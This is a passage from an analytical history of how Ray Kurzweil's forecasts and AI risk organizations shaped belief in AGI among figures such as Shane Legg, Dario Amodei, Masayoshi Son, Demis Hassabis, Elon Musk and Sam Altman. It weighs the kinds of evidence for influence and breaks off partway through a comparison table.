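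Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads a prediction. Kurzweil tends to be right that a technology will exist but wrong about how widely it will be used. In 2005, for instance, he expected computers to disappear as distinct objects by the end of the decade, with displays built into people's eyeglasses. Such glasses exist, and a lenient judge could call the prediction early, but people still carry their computers in their pockets.

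The drop in accuracy from Kurzweil's 2009 predictions to his 2019 ones matters more for the 2029 forecast than either score. He made both sets in the same book, which also gave the 2029 date, so the only difference was how far ahead he was looking, and he did worse over twenty years than over ten. But most of the predictions were about products and habits, which depend on what people want to buy. His forecasts of raw computing power have been much more accurate, and the date for human-level AI relies on those.

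### The forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's 1999 prediction was about the Turing test, which machines have already passed by one common standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had people chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes, then decide which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029 under stricter rules, which give expert judges hours of conversation. He has also made a harder prediction. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Machines are still some way from that, most obviously in physical work.

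With three years left, Kurzweil's 2029 date no longer looks extreme. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (November 2026), the blogger jefftk noted that after recent progress in automating AI research, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. That would make Kurzweil's date slightly late. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought superintelligent AI was possible a century later, but less likely than his fellow nerds believed. By then, Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had reached a date similar to Kurzweil's by much the same reasoning.

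Quiggin is still unconvinced. In October 2026 he republished his old review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". When he posted it again in late November, as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he applied the point about elasticity to the companies building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but have little effect on others, and investors may lose most of their money. Quiggin finds the second outcome a bit more plausible, though he grants that nobody can be sure. Even that outcome includes machines that transform mathematics, which he would have considered science fiction in 2005.

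Some people in the industry think the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts disagree with him, because AI systems can't yet learn as they go or make themselves smarter. The second reason is getting weaker as AI does more of the research that produces its successors, but it applies specifically to Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, 19 years after Altman's remark.

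## What counts as belief in AGI, and what counts as its source

Kurzweil didn't need the AI risk organizations to build his argument, but it doesn't follow that anyone in the technology industry came to believe in AGI because of him. To find out, one has to know what such a person believes, and what a book must do to count as the source of that belief. "Belief in AGI" can mean at least five claims:

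1. AGI is possible.
2. It is near, meaning that it will probably arrive within a few decades.
3. It would transform the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
4. It would be good for people on the whole.
5. It is worth staking money or a career on.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. An engineer in 2008 who has read Good's paper might expect human-level AI by 2040, and think that it will change everything and that whoever builds it will lose control of it. An economist might agree with her about the date and the scale but expect the machines to obey their owners. He worries that owners will stop caring what happens to workers they no longer need. Both think AGI is possible, near and transformative, but deny that it would be good. Only the engineer shares the worry about losing control of AI that SIAI was focused on by then, so pessimism about AGI doesn't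 show that someone got their beliefs from an AI risk organization.

The willingness to stake something on AGI is just as hard to interpret. The engineer might join an AI company because she thinks somebody will build AGI anyway and would prefer it to be someone careful. An investor who gives AGI only a 5 percent chance of arriving within twenty years might still put money in if success would return a hundred times the stake, since the average return would then be five times the stake. A professor who accepts all of the first four claims might keep teaching databases until retirement.

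Many believers think AGI would be good only if certain conditions hold. Altman, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, wants the industry to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably do what people want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called himself a cautious optimist and said the future was still to be written. Others expect these conditions not to be met. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman's essay, that the default is "for everything to be not fine".

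Kurzweil and the AI risk organizations agreed that AGI was possible and would transform the world. They disagreed mainly about how likely it was to go well. So we can't tell which of them a founder had been reading just from the founder's expectation that AGI will come soon.

### Four ways to be a source

A book can introduce the idea of AGI to someone who has never considered it, such as a teenager who finds *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in a library. It can also give someone who already knows the idea a reason to believe it. Most people who opened *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 had already seen thinking machines in films, so Kurzweil could add only his charts and predicted date.

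A book can also make an existing belief respectable. Someone who has privately expected AGI since college may keep quiet at work until a successful inventor publishes a bestseller on the subject. Finally, a movement can connect believers to one another. Some people will meet a co-founder or an investor at a conference of fellow believers, even if nobody there changes their mind.

Respectability and connections can matter a lot even if they create no new believers, because founders have to tell investors what their company is for. Hassabis recalls pitching British venture capitalists around 2010 on DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused", he says. If he remembers correctly, Kurzweil's bestseller, then five years old, had not made the idea respectable among those investors.

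Any of the four kinds of influence can apply to any of the five claims, so "Kurzweil was a source of belief in AGI" could mean twenty different things. It also matters who or what did the influencing. In *The Identity of the History of Ideas* (1968), the philosopher John Dunn reported a common complaint that histories of ideas read like sagas in which abstractions such as Science and Theology do all the great deeds. "The optimistic current" is such an abstraction and can't persuade anyone, although a particular book or talk can.

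### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Suppose a founder read Kurzweil and later came to expect AGI. Whether the book caused the belief depends partly on what "cause" means.

A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is the main explicit test of factual causation in English and American law. Lawyers call it the "but-for" test: would the harm have occurred but for the defendant's act? A sufficient cause is enough to bring about the effect. No book is enough to convince every reader, since people like Quiggin read *The Singularity Is Near* and remained unconvinced. At most, a book could be enough for certain readers in certain places, such as a programmer in Silicon Valley with some savings.

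Much of what people call a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. But it was a contributing cause, meaning an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire.

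Mackie wrote the full condition for an effect as (A and X) or Y. For a founder's belief, A might be reading Kurzweil, X a technical education and a taste for science fiction, and Y any other set of conditions sufficient for the same belief. Claiming that A caused the belief normally requires showing that A and X were present and Y was absent. The absence of Y is hard to show because Good's paper or a university course in AI could have been part of another sufficient set.

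If another route was also complete, the belief may have been overdetermined, which Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) defines as having more than one sufficient cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is two fires that join and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. The but-for test implies that neither fire caused the damage, since the house would still have burned if either had been missing. Courts reject that conclusion and hold both fire-setters liable.

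A source of belief in AGI is independent if it would have produced the belief even if the AI risk organizations had never existed. The optimistic current could be independent even if those organizations would also have produced the belief without it. The table shows the possibilities, assuming nothing else would have produced the belief.

| What was enough | Belief without AI risk organizations? | Belief without the optimistic current? |
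|---|---|---|
| Either one (overdetermination) | Yes | Yes |
| Only the optimistic current | Yes | No |
| Only the AI risk organizations | No | Yes |
| Only the two together | No | No |

A third cause, such as the success of deep learning, could turn every "no" in the table into a "yes", perhaps with a delay. In a similar legal case, one fire destroys a house that a second fire would have destroyed later, and the first fire is still the cause. Likewise, a book might lead someone to believe in 2005 what deep learning would have convinced them of in 2015, and in those ten years they could found a company and sell it.

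### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence of where a belief came from is a dated statement made at the time. An email from 2005 shows what its writer was willing to say then, whatever they came to think later, and sometimes it gives a reason. But people write for an audience. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* points out that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer" of the AI debate and that his essay is meant to persuade as well as inform. An old pitch to investors has the same problem. Statements from the time are also rare, because few people write down why they believe something when they start to believe it.

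Personal sacrifices are harder to fake than statements. According to Hassabis, DeepMind's founders took no salary while their couple of million dollars ran down and their program failed for months to win a single point at the video game Pong. People who do that probably think AGI is worth a career. But their sacrifice doesn't show who convinced them or whether they expected AGI to be good, so it ranks below a statement that gives reasons.

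An action also has to involve a real sacrifice to count as evidence of belief. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in 2026 the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI that improves itself. When investors fund the work on that scale, taking a job in it is weaker evidence of belief than doing it without a salary was in 2010.

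People looking back decades later often name a source for their belief, but memory is selective and people like a good origin story. On a podcast in July 2026, Altman said of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." In the same interview, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he recalled that a decade earlier superintelligence was something to discuss over lunch without expecting to see it. Both remarks can be true, since people sometimes wait for things they don't expect, but anyone who had only the first might conclude that Altman had always thought AGI was near.

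If someone doesn't mention a source when recalling their influences, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them. At Stanford, Hassabis traced his interest in AI to his teenage reading: science fiction, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and biographies of Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman. Kurzweil isn't on that list, but Hassabis was naming a few inspirations on stage more than thirty years later and probably left others out.

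Using the vocabulary alone is the weakest evidence. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, warned historians against crediting a writer with a view because of some "chance similarity of terminology". His example was Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who took from Aristotle a distinction between the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars argued over whether he had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, although that doctrine drew on a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that appeared some two centuries after his death. Skinner also pointed out that people can use the same words with incompatible intentions.

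### The readers who were not persuaded

All four kinds of evidence share a further weakness. They come mostly from people who ended up believing in AGI, and often from those who became famous for it. Suppose that 1,000 engineers worked in Silicon Valley in 2005, 600 of them read Kurzweil, and 50 of the 1,000 later founded AI companies. If 30 of the founders had read him, a journalist could truthfully report that 60 percent of AI founders were Kurzweil readers. But 5 percent of readers (30 of 600) and 5 percent of non-readers (20 of 400) would have founded companies, so reading him would have made no visible difference. If only two of the non-readers had founded companies, readers would have been ten times as likely to do so. Interviews with founders can't show whether reading Kurzweil made a difference, because they leave out everyone who read him and didn't found a company.

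Even a large gap between readers and non-readers would not prove influence, because people choose what to read. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) study the same problem among friends in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him. Or the two may have become friends because both were thrill-seekers, in which case Ian might have jumped without Joey. Or the bridge may have been collapsing under them both. They prove that observation alone generally can't separate influence from the tendency of similar people to become friends, unless researchers can measure the traits that bring them together or make strong assumptions.

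People with social ties often share surroundings that affect them all, as in the example of the collapsing bridge. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. Silicon Valley engineers went to the same conferences, but they also watched the same computers get cheaper every year and could have extended the trend themselves.

This is another reason to value dated statements. If an engineer dismissed AGI in a 2004 letter and argued for it in 2006 by citing Kurzweil's curves, prior interest in the subject is less likely to explain the belief. An engineer who had already predicted AGI in a 1998 letter could not have got the belief from Kurzweil's 2005 book, though the book could still have strengthened it.

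### "Singularity" in 2025 and 2026

Leaders of AI laboratories have begun to use Kurzweil's favourite word, "singularity", in public, but shared vocabulary is weak evidence of his influence. Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman sounds like Kurzweil when he describes technological progress as exponential and "one smooth curve", and when he expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit" while people and machines slowly merge. But he also writes about takeoff, the alignment problem and an early form of "recursive self-improvement", which are standard terms in writing about AI risk. Judging by vocabulary alone, one would have to trace his beliefs to both Kurzweil and writers on AI risk. The essay mentions no earlier writer, and much of its case rests on what recent AI systems can do.

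In May 2026 Hassabis closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He chose the word "singularity" deliberately. "We debated it back and forth", he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. At Stanford he said he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in about 2030, and credited the idea to science fiction writers. He also told Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. That explains why he used the word in 2026 but has little to do with why he began working on AI decades earlier.

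Other speakers use the word "singularity" just as loosely. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 and that Stripe had been "operating on that basis". In the same letter, they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In July, Altman said the world was in the singularity, but *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by December he thought it was only on the eve of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", so a person can expect enormous change from AI without using the word "singularity".

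Reporters also mix up the meanings. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress cannot be predicted, and contrasts it with Altman's gradual one. That description is closer to Vinge's view than to Kurzweil's, so Altman and Kurzweil agree on this point more than the article suggests.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year, and quoted Vinge to explain what it meant. A quotation is better evidence of a source than the word "singularity" alone, because it shows that the speaker knows an earlier writer's definition. But it doesn't show whether Clark came across that definition as a teenager or while preparing the speech.

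## What convinced the founders and investors

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gives the best evidence of Kurzweil's influence on the people who build AI, because he can say which book influenced him, roughly when he read it and what he took from it. In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how, at a time when hardly anyone was talking about AI, he had come to predict AGI for the late 2020s. Legg said he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

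Legg says two predictions in the book persuaded him: that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that an algorithm able to use more of both would become increasingly valuable, giving people a growing incentive to look for one. A better algorithm would then make computers and data worth more, which would attract more investment. Legg extended the trends and found that people should be able to train a model during the 2020s on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He guessed that big things would start to happen around then, and gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

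That date is a year earlier than Kurzweil's, and Legg reached it by a different argument. His argument requires only that somebody find an algorithm that keeps improving with scale, which is roughly what happened. It doesn't depend on brain scans or an estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's two trends gave Legg a reason for the belief, and Legg seems to have added the part of the argument that has held up best.

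Legg told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he made the forecast, and that he took it seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003 and wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and the two founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg can't have got the belief from the AI profession, because most AI researchers disagreed with him. He says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in deep learning, thought he was "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds in 2023.

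Older statements support both of these accounts, which Legg gave in 2023, when his forecast was starting to look good and could have coloured his memory. In a 2011 blog post, which Patel read back to him, Legg wrote that he would "once again" leave his prediction unchanged, so he had made it before. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. The distribution's long tail of late dates pulls its mean above its median, which was about 2027, counting from the end of 2011. Legg was therefore giving AGI slightly better than even odds by 2028.

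Despres, *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated interview on a fan wiki, probably contains an even earlier statement. Legg mentions his thesis, which he finished in 2008, and seems to mean 2015 when he talks about the middle of "the next decade", so the interview likely comes from 2008 or 2009. He expects a boom in AI around 2020 and machines that pass the human level in the mid-2020s. A fan wiki is a weak source, but the forecast matches the 2011 post. Legg, Kurzweil's most important reader, had adopted the trend lines but not the movement's vocabulary. He says he doesn't know much about extropians and doesn't know about a "singularity", though he expects things to get "really crazy" some time between 2025 and 2040.

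Kurzweil did not introduce Legg to the idea of thinking machines, though. Around the time he read the book, Legg had been working for Ben Goertzel, whose New York start-up, Webmind, was trying to build one. People who join a company like that are more likely than most to read a book like Kurzweil's. The book could plausibly explain Legg's predicted date for AGI and his change of career. TIME credits Legg and Goertzel with popularizing the term AGI, which Legg came up with in 2002 without knowing that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

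### Where Yudkowsky comes in

Keach Hagey, who wrote a 2025 biography of Sam Altman, reports that Yudkowsky also inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money* that all three founders had a connection to him. Legg fits Hagey's description best. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety "well before DeepMind". After his doctorate he won the $10,000 prize of the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine super intelligence, 31st October* (2009), the announcement of a talk he gave in London. The last topic it lists is whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

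The evidence suggests that Legg came across Kurzweil before Yudkowsky. He read Kurzweil around 2001 and returned to university in 2003, while the prize came in 2008 or later. But the prize shows only that contact had begun by then. SIAI had existed since 2000, and few people were thinking about AGI at the time, so Legg could have come across Yudkowsky in the same year as Kurzweil or even earlier.

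Even if he did, Legg gives Yudkowsky no part in the forecast. The two trends came from Kurzweil, and neither has anything to do with danger. Yudkowsky might have been the source of Legg's worry about AGI. Because of that worry, Legg has led DeepMind's work on keeping AGI under control. The subject was unpopular at first. The company's first safety hire, around 2013, agreed to work on it only part-time because he was afraid that dropping his other research would hurt his career.

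### Dario Amodei's two beginnings

The story that Kurzweil led Dario Amodei to AI comes from his sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, in a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile. She remembers that he first got interested in AI in college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. The book came out in September 2005 and Amodei finished his undergraduate degree in 2006, so if she has the order right, he read it in his last year at Stanford.

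He then studied biology at Princeton. His father had died in 2006 after a long illness, and Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that the loss moved him from theoretical physics to human disease. For his doctorate he recorded signals from the retina with a sensor he helped to invent, hoping to see what every cell in a complete piece of neural tissue was doing. His stated wish to cure diseases is enough to explain this work without assuming any influence from Kurzweil, whose estimate of the brain's computing power also began with the retina.

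In his account to Big Technology, AI became important only in his next job, at Stanford, where he studied proteins in and around tumours. The biology seemed to him "beyond human scale" because it needed hundreds or thousands of researchers, and machine learning seemed to be the only technology that might do their work. Around 2012 he noticed how quickly neural networks were improving at recognizing images. "I was like, 'Wow, this really works,'" he told Bloomberg Businessweek.

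Amodei joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014, about nine years after Kurzweil's book appeared. His team trained speech-recognition systems of different sizes and found that performance improved steadily as they used more computing power, more data and larger models. He says these "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. They became part of the evidence for scaling laws, the finding that larger training runs bring predictable gains. At OpenAI he led the work on GPT-3, a very expensive test of whether the trend would continue. The language model was about a hundred times the size of its predecessor.

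So Kurzweil probably introduced Amodei to the idea, and the experiments gave him a reason to stake his career on it. The book alone wasn't enough, or he would have gone into AI in 2006. It's harder to tell whether the book was necessary. Someone who has read several hundred pages about exponential trends may be quicker to believe in another one. But Greg Diamos, an early member of the same team at Baidu, called the same results the most significant discovery he had seen in his life, and the results are enough to explain his reaction without Kurzweil's influence.

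Amodei's sister's memory is decent evidence for the introduction. She knew him well and had no obvious reason to invent the story, but she was describing someone else's reading twenty years later. Legg may also have influenced him at about the same time. He told Patel that he had known Amodei "since 2005 or something" and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety. If that date is right, they met the year Kurzweil's book came out, when Legg already had a forecast for AGI, worried about its dangers and was halfway through a thesis on superintelligence.

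Amodei never adopted Kurzweil's Singularity as a whole, either. In an October 2024 essay, he predicted that AI could help double the human lifespan, which Kurzweil would welcome. But in the same essay he rejected the view, which he called "the Singularity," that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days.

### Masayoshi Son counts transistors

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has staked tens of billions of dollars on what he calls the Singularity. Alok Sama, a former senior executive of his, recalls in CNBC's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025) that Son brought it up the first time Sama came to his home for dinner. Sama also writes in Next Big Idea Club's *An Industry Insider Shares Stories of Madness and Genius* that Son talked to him "obsessively" about AI and the singularity ten years before ChatGPT.

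Ten years before ChatGPT would be late 2012, which is probably a little too early for these conversations. Sama told Partridge, in *Alok Sama on AI and how to invest in the future*, that his memoir covers six years at SoftBank, and he left in 2019. Unless the conversations started before he was hired, they began around 2013.

Masayoshi Son made his case in public when he presented SoftBank's "30-Year Vision", which *This 2010 SoftBank Deck Explains Masayoshi Son's Ruthless Ambition* (Marinova, 2017) dates to June 2010. In the text that SoftBank published, Son claims that the amount of computing a given sum could buy had grown by a factor of 3.5 quadrillion in a century. He compares brain cells to transistors because, he says, both are either on or off. He puts the number of cells in the human cerebrum at about 30 billion and predicts, from Moore's law, that a single chip would have more transistors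 than that in 2018.

Son's forecast of chips was good, since Nvidia's largest graphics chip at the time had 21 billion transistors. His comparison with the brain was much cruder than Kurzweil's, which allowed for about 1,000 connections per cell. If each connection needs its own transistor, the target rises from 30 billion transistors to 30 trillion, which takes ten more doublings. At two years per doubling, Son's crossing point moves from 2018 to 2038.

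Son adds that he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier. That would be about 1990, the year Kurzweil published his first book and nine years before the law of accelerating returns. Anyone who knew Moore's law and the rough number of cells in a brain could have done it, and Son was in the computer business. He may well have read Kurzweil later, and he must have got the word "singularity" from somebody. But in VentureBeat's *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son is investing to make the Singularity happen*, it is the reporter who mentions Kurzweil and Vinge. Son's belief looks like an example of Mackie's Y, since he could have reached it without the book.

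Son's spending began in earnest in 2016. In June he told shareholders that "the singularity is coming", according to Fortune (2016), and in July he agreed to buy the British chip designer Arm. To pay for it, he sold two game companies and part of SoftBank's stake in the Chinese retailer Alibaba. According to Fortune (2017), Son told a trade show that he had spent $32 billion on Arm because chips were about to overtake brains. He predicted machines with an IQ of 10,000. That number is meaningless on the IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, because it would be 660 standard deviations above the average person.

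Son told VentureBeat that the Singularity, which he expected within 30 years, was the biggest theme behind a new $100 billion investment fund. Much of the fund's money then went into companies that would do little to bring the Singularity closer, such as the office-rental firm WeWork. His later investment in OpenAI fits his stated belief much better. At the end of 2025 SoftBank completed a $40 billion commitment to OpenAI, including about $11 billion from co-investors, and held roughly 11 percent of the company. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, a sceptical account that draws on CNBC's reporting, says SoftBank sold its entire $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia to help raise the money.

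Asked about the danger in 2016, Son compared the Singularity to fire, which makes life better if people use it properly, and said it could be "super dangerous" in the wrong form. The question was about science fiction, so he didn't need an AI risk organization to tell him that. There is no sign that one ever influenced him, which makes him the clearest example of someone who believed in the Singularity without that influence. Yet the company that received his largest AI investment exists partly because other people feared AI.

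### What Bill Gates endorsed

In his blurb for *The Singularity Is Near*, Bill Gates calls Kurzweil the best person he knows at predicting the future of artificial intelligence. Admirers have repeated the line ever since, often as if it were evidence of what Gates himself believes.

When Gates praised Kurzweil's forecasting, he didn't say that he expected human-level AI by 2029, or that Kurzweil had changed Gates's mind about anything. He could consider Kurzweil the best forecaster he knew and still think him too optimistic. Kurzweil's own book suggests that he did think so. In a conversation Kurzweil recounts there, Gates agrees with him 99 percent but finds his optimism close to religious faith.

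Gates's later statements are even less enthusiastic. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015, he said that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Elon Musk on this and didn't mention Kurzweil. Metz and colleagues report that even in 2022 he told OpenAI's leaders over dinner that he doubted large language models could work. He said he would stay sceptical until one could do something that required critical thinking, such as passing an Advanced Placement biology exam. Five months later OpenAI's leaders came back with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right.

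The dinner doesn't contradict the blurb, because a person could accept every date in Kurzweil's book and still doubt one particular method. But it does show that seventeen years after praising Kurzweil, Gates was waiting for a result rather than for a trend line to reach a certain point. The endorsement probably did more to make Kurzweil respectable to other people, since a programmer who was embarrassed to take the Singularity seriously could point to the founder of Microsoft.

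Some of the reasons for investing in Anthropic did not require a belief in AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of the company's first investors, told Big Technology that an investor at that stage has "essentially no data" and has to decide based on the people. He had met Amodei socially and thought him a brilliant scientist. Amodei says he promised investors that his team could build leading models for a tenth of the usual cost. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, had different reasons for investing a reported $500 million. Amodei describes him as bullish on AI and interested in safety. He was one of several early backers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most efficient ways to do good and had come to treat AI risk as one of its main causes.

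### Hassabis before he met Legg

Demis Hassabis would probably have worked on AI even if Kurzweil had never written about it. He was a chess prodigy, and in 1988, before he was a teenager, he wrote a program for his Amiga home computer that played the board game Othello. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* reports that the program beat his little brother. Kurzweil's first book came out two years later, and SIAI was founded ten years after that.

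*Inside The Infinity Machine*, UX Magazine's interview with Demis Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, says that Hassabis read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at Cambridge in 1994 and decided that formal logic alone would not be enough to build intelligence. Many of his professors would have disagreed. He had by then worked as a professional game designer, starting at 16. O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis* says he then spent a decade in start-ups that made games and simulations before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. This is a well-documented route to the belief that AGI is possible and worth a career. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

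It is less clear where Hassabis got the belief that AGI was near enough to start a company. He has often said that the founders saw DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, ending around 2030. That plan closely fits Legg's forecast of 2028, which came from reading Kurzweil. Hassabis could have reached the same figure by himself. But Kurzweil may also have influenced him through Legg, even if Hassabis never read the books, and asking Hassabis about his favourite authors would not reveal that.

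Concern about the dangers of AI seems to have brought Hassabis and Legg together. Accounts of DeepMind's beginnings describe them bonding over a lecture that Legg gave on the subject in 2009. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes one such lecture, which Legg gave on 31 October to about 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group. His last slide, titled "the Halloween Scenario", drew two conclusions from three assumptions about the early 2020s. Nothing places Hassabis in the audience, so this may not have been the lecture they bonded over. Either way, Legg, whose predicted dates came from Kurzweil, was warning transhumanists about AI that year.

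By 2010 Hassabis was dealing directly with people concerned about AI risk. Yudkowsky introduced him to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Mallaby writes that Hassabis also shared the assumption that AI would be safest if a single project built it first, and imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded place to do so. When Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, Hassabis sold to Google even though Facebook offered the founders more money. Facebook would not accept the founders' conditions, which included an independent board to oversee AGI, and Hassabis had concluded that Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Turning down the larger offer suggests that he believed in AGI and wasn't just using the idea to attract investors.

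### The warning that reached Elon Musk

Elon Musk became interested in AGI after Hassabis gave him reason to fear it. The two met around 2012 and had lunch in the canteen at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars in case something terrible happened on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk was speechless because he hadn't thought of that danger. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, which TIME excerpted, Musk was silent for almost a minute before deciding that Hassabis might be right.

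He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. Both accounts rely on people's memories of a good story, so the minute of silence may have been exaggerated. But they agree on the main point, and he did make the investment.

The conversation can't have created all of Musk's belief in AGI. If he had considered intelligent machines impossible, he would have dismissed what Hassabis said. He probably already thought that AGI was possible but had never considered that it might be close or dangerous enough to do something about. Hassabis gave him that idea, drawing on Legg and the circle around Yudkowsky, so an AI risk organization influenced the conversation indirectly.

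Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, influenced Musk directly. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His worry led him to help found OpenAI in 2015, after he had lost DeepMind to Google and quarrelled with Google's Larry Page about whether machines would destroy humanity. Metz and colleagues note the paradox that the people who say they are most worried about AI are among those most determined to build it.

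### Sam Altman's early statements

Sam Altman's recollections of his own beliefs conflict, but he wrote two blog posts about AI before OpenAI existed. In the first, from February 2014, he recounted telling a friend that AI was the technology trend most worth watching. He admitted that it might well not work. He was hopeful because Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who taught at Altman's old university, Stanford, had a theory that the brain learns with a single algorithm. If so, programmers might need to discover only one thing. This scientific argument relies on neither Kurzweil's curves nor Yudkowsky's warnings.

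By February 2015 Altman's tone had changed. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also returned to the idea of a single algorithm, recalling that it had made his undergraduate adviser excited about machine intelligence again. Altman left Stanford in 2005, so this would have been around the time Kurzweil's book came out. In the second part of the post, he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, and especially Dario Amodei.

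That list is unusually good evidence because it wasn't written to explain OpenAI's origins. It shows that the head of an AI risk organization was among Altman's readers ten months before OpenAI launched. Altman's reasoning for starting a company began with the danger of AI. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

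Altman has since given Yudkowsky even more credit. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of this was surely teasing, because Yudkowsky thinks accelerating AGI is catastrophic and Altman suggested he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Still, the specific claims fit the older evidence, at least on the decision to start OpenAI. The blog posts suggest that Altman's belief that AGI is possible goes back to his time at Stanford.

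### The cases side by side

Everyone here who founded an AI laboratory had been in contact with the AI risk organizations, or with people close to them, before founding it. The dates in the table show that some of them already believed in AGI before that contact.

| Person | Main source | Date | Strength of the evidence | AI risk organization also present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which gave him two trends to reason from | About 2001 | Strong: his own detailed account, a forecast in writing by 2011 and a change of career | Yes by the time of the prize, after his 2008 doctorate; possibly much earlier |
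| Amodei | *The Singularity Is Near* for the idea, results at Baidu for the conviction | 2005–06, then 2014–15 | Moderate for the book (his sister's memory), strong for the results (his own account) | None known in 2005, though he knew Legg; yes by 2015 |
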